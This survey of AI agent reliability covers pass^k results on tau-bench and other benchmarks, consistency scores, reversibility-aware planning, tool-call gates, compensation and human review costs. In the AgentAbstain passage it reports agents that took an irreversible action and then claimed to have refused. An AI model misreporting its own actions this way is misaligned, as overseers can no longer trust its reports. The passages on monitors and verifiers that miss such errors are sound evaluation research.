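If every retail task had been equally hard, GPT-4o's score would have fallen from 61% to 2% at pass^8. It actually fell to under 25%, so GPT-4o must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

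Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, 55% involved wrong information or a wrong detail in a tool call, 25% a wrong decision, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed.

The agent could not undo one of its wrong decisions within the test. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must include every item in a single call. A customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged one straight away and then could not exchange the other. The customer had agreed to the first exchange without knowing about the rule, so asking for confirmation didn't prevent the mistake.

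### Newer versions of τ-bench

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since released two new versions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain what to do with them. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added banking tasks and voice calls and corrected many of the older tasks.

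The banking tasks come from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). An agent must search 698 internal documents for the bank's rules and for the names of some of the tools it needs. The 97 tasks require about ten tool calls each, on average. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it.

GPT-5.2 had the best result for a single attempt, 25.5%, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Again, the tasks differed in difficulty, since a 25.5% chance of success on every task would give a pass^4 of only 0.4%. Searching was only part of the problem, because even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best result was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

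Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% on the banking tasks, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 just behind. But it reports one score per model and doesn't report pass^k. If 51.3% is the average success rate, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%, so we can't tell from the score whether agents have become more consistent or solve more tasks only some of the time.

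*τ-Voice* also reports pass@1. GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio.

### Measuring consistency separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from the success rate. Their study first appeared in February 2026, with a later version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed.

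They score how consistent an agent's results are with this formula:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance has a true score of 0, but it would average 0.2 over batches of five runs, because small samples exaggerate consistency.

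Consistency can fall even when a model improves, because a model that always fails also counts as consistent. If a model always fails a task and its successor succeeds 80% of the time, true consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, while pass^5 rises from 0 to 33%.

On the study's dashboard for Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent succeeds in 78.5% of runs and has a consistency of 0.50, while another succeeds in 32.1% and has a consistency of 0.69. The second agent is more consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

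All the consistency scores on that page are multiples of 1/26. They therefore appear to be the share of the 26 tasks with the same result in all five runs, not the result of the formula above. (Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for spotting a mistake in the formula in an earlier draft.)

If so, we can also estimate pass^5 from the page. The best agent succeeded in 83.1% of its runs and had the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks. It must therefore have passed between 17 and 20 tasks all five times, which gives a pass^5 of 65–77%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the same success rate would have given a pass^5 of about 40%.

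### Other kinds of reliability

Besides consistency, the study's reliability profile includes robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results), and safety.

Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but performed them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. A different order doesn't always cause a failure, but it can matter when a payment comes before the check that should have stopped it.

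To test robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. Rewording caused the most trouble for several models. Most models performed well despite tool faults, but that test may have been too easy. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in their pseudocode the software retries a failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would still fail.

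Newer models estimated their overall success rates better than older ones, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong, and some were worse. An agent can correctly report that it succeeds 80% of the time and still be unable to usefully warn the operator which tasks it will fail.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even as accuracy rose on both. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that gains in capability don't automatically bring reliability.

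The evidence supports a weaker version of that conclusion. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many models, so it had little room to improve. Consistency can fall when a model begins to solve tasks that it used to fail. Predictability partly depends on accuracy because it uses the Brier score, which compares each stated confidence with the result. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate. The slow overall trend therefore combines several effects, and the separate scores are more informative.

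The study does not include safety in this average. The most recent leading models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The study used GPT-4o to judge violations and their severity, so these results depend on its accuracy.

### Would better agents make reliability scores unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a known set of tasks, which its operator can plan for, while the other fails unpredictably. This is part of their reply to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but say that today's agents are far from that and that researchers keep creating harder tests.

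The objection is nearly right on easy tasks, but not on the banking tasks, where the leading models succeed about half the time. As accuracy rises, consistency has less room to vary. At an average success rate of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%. At 99%, it must be between 92% and 99%, and at 99.9% it is at least 99.2%.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone brainstorming with an agent wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users should weight or leave out measures to suit their purpose. The case for consistency is strong for refunds, because two customers in the same situation should get the same answer.

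The study tested only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, leaving mostly small variations from the hardware and software that run the model. They warn that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

### Reworded requests and faulty tools

In practice, customers phrase the same request in many ways, and tools sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines these variations with repeated trials to produce a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of attempts that must all succeed, ε is how much the request is changed, and λ is the rate of tool faults.

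The experiments were small, covering 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two attempts in each setting and 1,280 runs in total. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. Gupta ran each model with two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original requests to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the most heavily reworded ones. GPT-4o ended at almost the same level. The reworded requests also included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so some may have been harder.

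The results for tool faults are less certain. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts, and in 93.75% when a service refused calls because the agent had made too many. Gupta concludes that these refusals reduce success the most, but the difference is four runs out of 80 and could be due to chance. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could also be due to chance.

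Without tool faults, ReAct's results on repeated attempts were:

| Area | pass@1 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 100% | 100% |
| Customer support | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Travel | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Online shopping | 87.5% | 75.0% |

In every row, pass^2 is as low as it can be for that success rate, which means that no pair of attempts failed twice. For example, if 12.5% of attempts fail and each failure is in a different pair, 25% of pairs contain a failure and pass^2 is 75%. These failures therefore look like chance failures, unlike many of those on τ-bench. But the table is weak evidence because its percentages don't fit the stated design. With five tasks in each area and 30 runs, 87.5% would be 26.25 successes.

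Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% success in practice from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Gupta's results come from 20 artificial tasks and can't support such a general rule, but the warning about rewording agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' results.

### Repeated trials on longer tasks

The tasks in these benchmarks are fairly short, but *Beyond pass@1* extends repeated trials to longer ones. It uses 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split equally into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. Every attempt used a fresh copy of the workspace and a temperature of 0.7.

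Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest, but the drop varied widely by type of work. On the paper's partial-credit score, which counts completed subtasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15–25 for a software task that takes a person just as long.

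Model rankings also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest. MiniMax M2.5 fell only from 93.9% to 82.8%. An operator who tested only short tasks could have chosen the wrong model for long ones.

The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but the curves it plots show pass@1. MiniMax M2.5's pass@1 of 82.8% on the longest tasks is compatible with a pass^3 anywhere from 57% to 83%. The paper therefore mainly provides evidence about how success changes with task length, not about how consistently a model succeeds when it repeats the same task.

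The paper also divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones. This ratio is at least 2.37 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six. The paper presents a high ratio as a sign of capability. Much of the difference follows from the models' average success rates, because a pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0% or 100%. MiniMax M2.5's average success rates alone give a ratio of 2.4, compared with a measured 2.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, they give 0.31, compared with a measured 0.26.

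Adding a notepad to the harness for important observations didn't improve the partial-credit score on long tasks for any of the ten models, and it lowered the score for some. The paper suggests that writing and rereading notes used up steps the agents needed for the task.

Outages can also distort a reliability test. In a trial run of the benchmark, three models on free accounts reached their daily limit after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%. The researchers excluded those runs and used paid accounts for the full study.

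### What pass^k leaves out

Every trial in these tests starts from a clean state, but in real use each run starts with whatever the last one left behind. Suppose a customer-service agent with the standard error rates, which repairs 90% of its reversible errors, works on the same customer's records eight times. With a fresh copy of the records each time, it would fail about 1.1 times on average. If instead every irreversible error also made all later runs fail, it would fail about 2.2 times. The chance of eight successes is 31% in both cases, because pass^k depends only on whether any run fails, not on what happens after the first failure.

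A run that counts as a success can also do damage. Because τ-bench grades mainly the final database, an agent could return an item without the customer's explicit consent and still pass, as Yao and colleagues point out. An agent that told the customer someone else's address could also pass if the database ended up correct.

Pass^k counts all failures equally, regardless of how much money they lose. Agent A has frequent $100 losses and agent B has rare $100,000 losses, but their average losses are equal. If all their other runs succeed, pass^8 is 43% for agent A and 99.9% for agent B.

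The score also depends on the simulated customer. If the customer ruined 2% of trials at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 85%. GPT-4 played the customer in the original τ-bench tests, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 on τ²-bench, so a difference between two published scores may come from the customer rather than the agent. The customer can also be too trusting. One simulated customer who wanted a particular kind of lamp approved the wrong one on the agent's recommendation, without checking its features.

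Wrong answer keys, such as those in the original τ-bench, make a correct agent fail the same task every time, which lowers pass^k but makes the agent look consistent. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the cleaned set, accuracy was higher on the cleaned set in every case, but consistency didn't reliably improve.

Finally, eight attempts are far too few to reveal a rare failure. If an agent passes a task eight times out of eight, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. If it passed all 115 retail tasks eight times each, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its average failure rate at about 0.3%. Those 920 runs would cost about $560 at Yao and colleagues' 2024 cost of $0.61 per run for the agent and customer together. Showing that a severe loss happens less than once in 10,000 runs would take 30,000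 runs without such a loss. They would cost about $18,000, and someone would still have to check each run for harm that the database doesn't record.

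## Planning that takes reversibility into account

Testing can't practically rule out errors that are rare but very harmful, so some researchers instead change how agents choose their actions. An agent can avoid steps it can't undo, or take extra care before them. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

### A formal definition

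Suppose an agent takes action a in state s. The action's reversibility within K steps is the chance of getting back to s under the best possible policy:

φ_K(s, a) = max over policies π of P(return to s within K steps, taking a and then following π)

The action is reversible at level δ if this chance is at least δ. With δ = 0.95 and K = 20, for example, some policy must bring the agent back within 20 steps at least 95% of the time.

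Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on K, the budget for undoing it. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them. Reversing one push against a wall takes 17 actions, so the push is reversible with a budget of 20 steps but irreversible with a budget of 10. For an agent in a company, the budget could also be money or staff time.

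Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what counts as the same state. A refund reverses a charge if the state includes only the account balance, but not if it also includes the account history.

### Staying where return is possible

Most early methods for exploring an unknown environment assumed that an agent could always get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a helicopter that has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their agent follows only plans that would let it return home with probability at least δ if it were recalled at a random moment.

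They also explain why simpler rules fail. A list of safe actions isn't enough, because the same action can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. In one of their examples, two exits are equally likely to be the way home, and the agent doesn't know which one is. An agent that knows its company keeps backups somewhere, but not how to restore them, is in a similar position.

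Deciding whether a sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm first finds the best route home from every state, then looks for the most informative plan whose estimated chance of return stays above δ. The estimate is never too high, so the plan is safe but sometimes overcautious. In one small example, the algorithm overestimated the risk by a factor of two. The guarantee depends on the agent having accurate beliefs about what it might find.

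They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The rover had 15,000 steps to explore a 2 km by 1 km area. The table gives the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
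| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no return requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a likely return helped up to a point, but a rover that needed only a 70% chance of return learned almost five times as much as one that needed 98%. The rovers with a return requirement took roughly 5 to 11 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for the one without.

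### Learning a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs an explicit model of the environment. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues removed that requirement in *Leave no Trace* (2017) by training two policies together. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting state.

While it trains, the reset policy also learns a value function, which estimates how well a reset would go after a given action in a given state. If a reset earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is roughly the chance that the reset will succeed. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks the value, and if it is below a threshold, cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. A person has to reset the environment only after several reset attempts fail.

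In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated robot that learned to run near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up with a much higher reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

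The value function can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 versions of it and usually cancelled an action if any version gave a low value. With only one version, the agent failed the puck task.

The method has two limitations that matter as much for office work as for robots. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. A payment agent would first have to send some real money to the wrong people. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

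### Penalising lost options

Some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to argue against strict bans on such actions. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward, so an agent can still take an irreversible action when the task is worth it.

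The obvious penalty is for making the earlier state unreachable, but it has the same maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After the first vase, the agent has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, measures how many options the agent has lost:

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

R(y, x) measures how easily the agent can get from y to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the state used for comparison. Suppose all 1,000 states of an environment are reachable at first. If pushing a box to the right makes 50 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.05, and if pushing it into a corner makes 400 unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. If neither push could be exactly reversed, the simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

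Choosing the baseline is harder than it looks:

- **The starting state.** The agent may prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** The agent may undo its own work. After earning a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it put the vase back to be smashed. A refund agent with this penalty might charge the customer again.
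- **What would have happened without the latest action.** This avoided both problems in the tests. But in a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would pay no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

With the last baseline, relative reachability produced near-optimal behaviour in the sushi, vase and box environments. The simpler penalty failed in the box environment with every baseline. These environments were tiny grid worlds. The method compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to predict what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation isn't feasible in much larger environments.

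### Learning from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues found an easier way to detect irreversibility. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible change probably separates them. Ferret, a co-author, explains this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always on the table before it is in pieces, but a ball bounces back, so a recording shows it on the floor before the table as often as the reverse.

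The measure is called precedence:

precedence(A, B) = pairs in which A comes before B / all pairs of A and B

It is 1 for the glass and 0.5 for the ball. The algorithm estimates it without any human labels:

1. Record an agent's runs and sample pairs of events that lie close together in time.
2. Shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which event came first.
3. When the agent considers an action leading from A to B, ask the network how likely A is to come before B.
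4. If the answer is above a chosen threshold, treat the action as irreversible.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the result in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each apparently irreversible action, so the agent can still take one if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control blocks such actions and has the agent choose again until it picks one that seems reversible.

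One test of the penalty used a field where walking on the grass left a permanent brown trail. An ordinary agent tended to take the shortest route and spoiled some of the grass. An agent with the penalty kept to the path, although the task's own reward did not discourage walking on the grass.

The blocking version had its best result on Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Ferret reports that with a well-chosen filter threshold, an agent choosing random actions kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically scored below 3,000. Ferret describes this as safety from the very first step, but the filter needs earlier data to learn from, and someone has to find the right threshold, because the same random agent did much worse with lower ones.

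Sokoban was a harder test because only about 1% of actions there are irreversible, so most of a detector's flags could be false alarms. That rate is close to the 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The penalty still reduced the number of dead ends, and the agent learned to solve nearly all levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, so a filter that blocked every irreversible action would have made those levels impossible.

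### Where temporal order misleads

Precedence measures what agents usually do, which can differ from what they could do. Suppose an action is easy to reverse, but agents reverse it in only one run out of ten. Ten runs then contain ten pairs in the original order and one in the opposite order, so precedence is 10/11, or 91%. With a threshold of 90%, the algorithm would classify the action as irreversible. Similarly, if an agent always logs in before searching, the algorithm would classify logging in as irreversible.

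*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists four weaknesses of the method, including this dependence on habits. Another is the fixed time window. If the algorithm compares only events within ten steps of each other, it misses the 17-action reversal in Sokoban. The method also uses a single threshold for very different situations and has no way to undo a bad move.

The opposite mistake, treating an irreversible action as reversible, is more dangerous for office agents. After sending an email, an agent may return to exactly the screen it had before. If the log records only the screen and not the recipient's inbox, the "before" and "after" screens appear in both orders, and sending looks reversible.

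Sorstkins and colleagues replace precedence with a direct count. For each action in each state, their program records how often the agent returns to that state within K steps, and it penalises actions with few returns. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also rolls the agent back to its previous state. On a grid with a cliff, falls decreased by more than 99.8% and average reward rose by about 55%.

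In their tests with individual components removed, most of the gain came from the rollback, so the result is weaker evidence about planning. The simulator provides the rollback, which can undo even a fall off the cliff. An agent that could reverse every bad payment this way wouldn't need to predict which payments were irreversible. The direct count still depends on the agent's habits, because it records how often the agent does return, while the formal definition concerns how often it could.

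An agent can also use a learned reversibility estimate to decide when to call a person. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a classifier learns to recognise states that the agent can't leave by itself, and the agent requests help when it seems to be in one. This saves time when a robot is stuck, but it can't prevent an irreversible action such as a payment, because the agent asks for help only afterwards.

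### Labelling an agent's tools

Language-model agents rarely get thousands of attempts in one fixed environment, so developers mostly label tools by hand instead of learning reversibility from experience. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that uses such labels to block risky tool calls. It has five tiers:

1. Another tool exactly reverses the action.
2. The action is reversible while some condition holds, such as a deadline that hasn't passed.
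3. Another tool compensates for the action at a loss, such as a cancellation fee.
4. The action permanently uses something up.
5. The action has an effect outside the system.

Before a state-changing call, the gate searches the labels for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Each action in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, and the lowest is the score for the whole sequence. Tiers 4 and 5 always score 0. If a compensation loses 30% of the value and the label is otherwise certain, it scores 0.7. The gate blocks anything below 0.8, so it would block the original call in this case too.

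Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The table gives average task reward without and with the gate.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
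| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

The gate raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weaker models on airline tasks but more than halved the retail scores of the two strongest. A plausible reason is that the gate checks only whether an action can be undone, not whether it is right. Blocking changes would then help a weak agent, which makes many wrong ones, but hurt a strong agent, which makes more correct ones. Customers of an online shop also often ask for the kind of change that the gate blocks.

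Kang and colleagues caution that the reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. They also can't separate the benefit of searching for an undo sequence from the effect of blocking more calls. On airline tasks, two simpler safeguards also improved most of the weaker models' scores, though by less. A version of the gate that asks the user for confirmation instead of refusing might avoid many of the losses, but there are no comparable results for it yet.

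### Can models judge reversibility themselves?

Hand labelling is slow, and Waghmare and Sufi's disagreements over tool classes suggest it is also uncertain. Asking the model whether an action can be undone would be simpler, but there is little direct evidence on how accurately models answer. Kang and colleagues compared task rewards for POLAR and a critic based on a language model, but not how often each judged reversibility correctly.

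*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests a related ability, recognising when not to act at all. It grades agents using both a fixed check of their tool calls and a language model's assessment of their final reply. This combination exposed agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A monitor that read only the final reply would have counted those runs as safe, so a test of reversibility judgement has to check what the agent did before it replied.

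### Making actions easier to undo

Developers can also change the tools so that fewer actions are irreversible. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that runs agents' actions, lets the agent act first and has a person review the outcome, on the premise that people can often judge a result more easily than they can supervise every step. This is safe only if the person can undo the action or something limits the damage.

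Some services have no undo function, so GoEX saves a local copy of an email before deleting it and can restore the message from that copy. This is a form of soft deletion, in which "delete" hides the data or moves it elsewhere for a while. The copy has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike PocketOS's backups. Saving a copy also can't reverse the sending of a message.

Delayed commitment covers some of those cases. The agent places a payment or an email in a queue, and the harness releases it later. Until then, the agent or a person can cancel it without consequences. In the standard case, suppose the harness holds all five irreversible actions until the end of the run and the agent catches 90% of the errors in them, as it does for its other steps. The success rate then rises from 86% to 90%. As with option value, the delay helps only if new information can arrive in the meantime.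 Delay doesn't work if a later step depends on the completed payment.

A dry run shows what an action would change without carrying it out. At PocketOS, a dry run of the deletion could have listed the production database among the items it would delete. A person or a rule still has to identify the result as wrong. POLAR's gate does less than a dry run because it compares a proposed call with the current state but doesn't simulate the resulting state.

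### Transactions and compensation

Many tasks involve several changes that make sense only together. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a rental car, the customer has paid for two parts of a trip that won't happen.

In 1987, database researchers proposed the saga to deal with this problem. A saga is a long transaction split into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action. If a later part fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, here cancelling the hotel and then the flight. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language-model agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM as a process in which a model writes a plan, a person approves it, and a model then turns it into code that includes a compensation for each operation.

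Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensations and their inputs, so the recovery can go wrong. Unexpected problems can also trigger resource-intensive rounds of replanning. Their alternative, RAC, moves recovery into the harness. It logs every tool call and, where possible, looks up compensations in a list, for example "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes the earlier actions in reverse order and tells the agent what happened.

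On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times, and sometimes more than eight times, as efficient in time and tokens as recovery planned by a language model. These figures don't measure how much damage remains after recovery.

RAC also takes a risk when it can't find a compensation for a tool, because it then treats the tool as having no side effects. That works for a lookup, but if a payment tool had no listed compensation, a rollback would leave the payment in place. POLAR instead blocks state-changing calls that it finds no way to undo. This safer default causes more refusals, which may be acceptable for payments but not for routine edits.

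*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats compensation, an action that offsets an earlier one, as part of the permission to act, so a rule that allows an action also allows its compensation. It lists three remaining difficulties: some effects cannot be offset, saving checkpoints uses resources, and several agents may have built on one another's changes. If one agent reserves a room and another invites guests to it, cancelling the reservation leaves the guests without a room.

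The permission needed to undo an action can also expire before anyone notices the error. An agent might send a payment on Monday with a login that is no longer valid on Wednesday, when someone finds the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found no study that scored rollback in this situation. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded (6%) had any rollback mechanism.

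### When a check pays

Where no undo is available, the remaining option is to check the action first. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the average loss if it is, c the share of errors that the check catches, and C the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − c)pL. The check therefore pays if:

p × c × L > C

In the standard case, the error rate p is 1%. If a person catches 90% of errors and each review costs $5, a review is worth its cost when the average loss from an error is more than $5 / 0.009, or about $556. An automatic check that costs five cents and catches the same share of errors is worth its cost when the average loss is more than about $6.

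False alarms raise these figures. If the check wrongly stops a share f of correct actions, and each false alarm costs D, the condition becomes:

p × c × L > C + (1 − p) × f × D

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a cost of $10 per false alarm, the automatic check saves money only if the average loss is above about $61. The false alarms then cost ten times as much as the check itself. A gate like POLAR's can also make a good agent worse through false alarms.

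The table compares different places in the standard run to apply a check that catches 90% of errors. The calculation assumes that the agent already repairs 90% of its errors at the reversible steps, and that the check catches 90% of the rest.

| Steps checked | Checks per run | Runs that succeed | Runs with an irreversible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86% | 4.9% |
| The five irreversible steps | 5 | 90% | 0.5% |
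| The 95 reversible steps | 95 | 94% | 4.9% |
| All steps | 100 | 99% | 0.5% |

Checking the reversible steps raises the success rate more in total than checking the irreversible ones, but requires 19 times as many checks. Each check at an irreversible step adds about ten times as much to the success rate as a check at a reversible step, because the agent has no other chance to repair an error there. It also prevents more serious errors. SABER's safeguard checks before every state-changing action, which is a compromise between the two.

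The formula uses the average loss, so it can undervalue checks against rare disasters. If one irreversible error in 500 costs $100,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average loss per error is $200 and a check is worth at most $1.80. A firm that would go bankrupt after a single $100,000 loss should be willing to pay more.

### Delays and approval by habit

Human checks also take time. If a 20-minute run stops for confirmation five times and each answer takes an hour, the run lasts more than five hours. If no later steps depend on those five actions, the agent can queue them for a person to review together in one stop.

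Reviewers may also stop reading requests carefully, since at a 1% error rate, approving everything is right 99 times in 100. Suppose a reviewer properly reads only one request in five and catches 90% of the errors in those. The overall catch rate is then 18%, and the five checks raise the success rate from 86% to only 87%, while the agent still has to wait for each approval.

Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss. Automated reviewers have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of 95 failed runs, and in all 44 a verifier had approved something it shouldn't have. The underlying errors ranged from invented facts to a task description garbled before work began. A reviewer that sees only the agent's own summary can't catch most of these. Wang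 and colleagues estimate that checking the agent's beliefs against the actual environment, for example by looking up the account number again before a payment, could have caught the error in 43% of the runs.

### The limit of checkpoints

Many harnesses save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash or go back after a mistake. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse changes to the outside world, so the agent may repeat an action it has already committed.

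Suppose the harness in the standard case crashes at step 60, after the agent has sent three of its five payments, and restores the agent to the start of the run. The agent's context no longer contains any record of the payments, so it sends all three again. The customers receive the money twice, even though each of the agent's decisions is correct given the information in its context.

Conventional software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that this protection can fail with agents, because the model rewrites the request each time. If the wording changes slightly, a key calculated from the text won't match the original key. A safer design gives each intended payment its own number and stores that number, with the result, outside the checkpoint. Before paying, the harness checks whether that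 payment has already gone out.

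## Repeated sampling and voting on each step

A harness can also ask the model for the same decision several times and act on the most common answer. In the standard case of 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step, a short vote at every step would raise the share of error-free runs from 37% to 99% if errors were independent across samples. Language models often repeat the same mistake, so the gains in practice range from almost the full predicted improvement to none.

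### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1956) studied circuits in which every component sometimes gives the wrong output. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he proposed carrying each signal on many wires and restoring the majority value at intervals, using components that could also fail. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that if the components are reliable enough, sufficient redundancy drives the chance of error towards zero. The corrections have to happen during the computation, before errors build up.

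If each of three samples has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least two of them are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With a two-out-of-three vote at every step, 97% of 100-step runs would have no errors.

Software engineers proposed a similar method called N-version programming in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority output. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the method was mostly used in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the method again.

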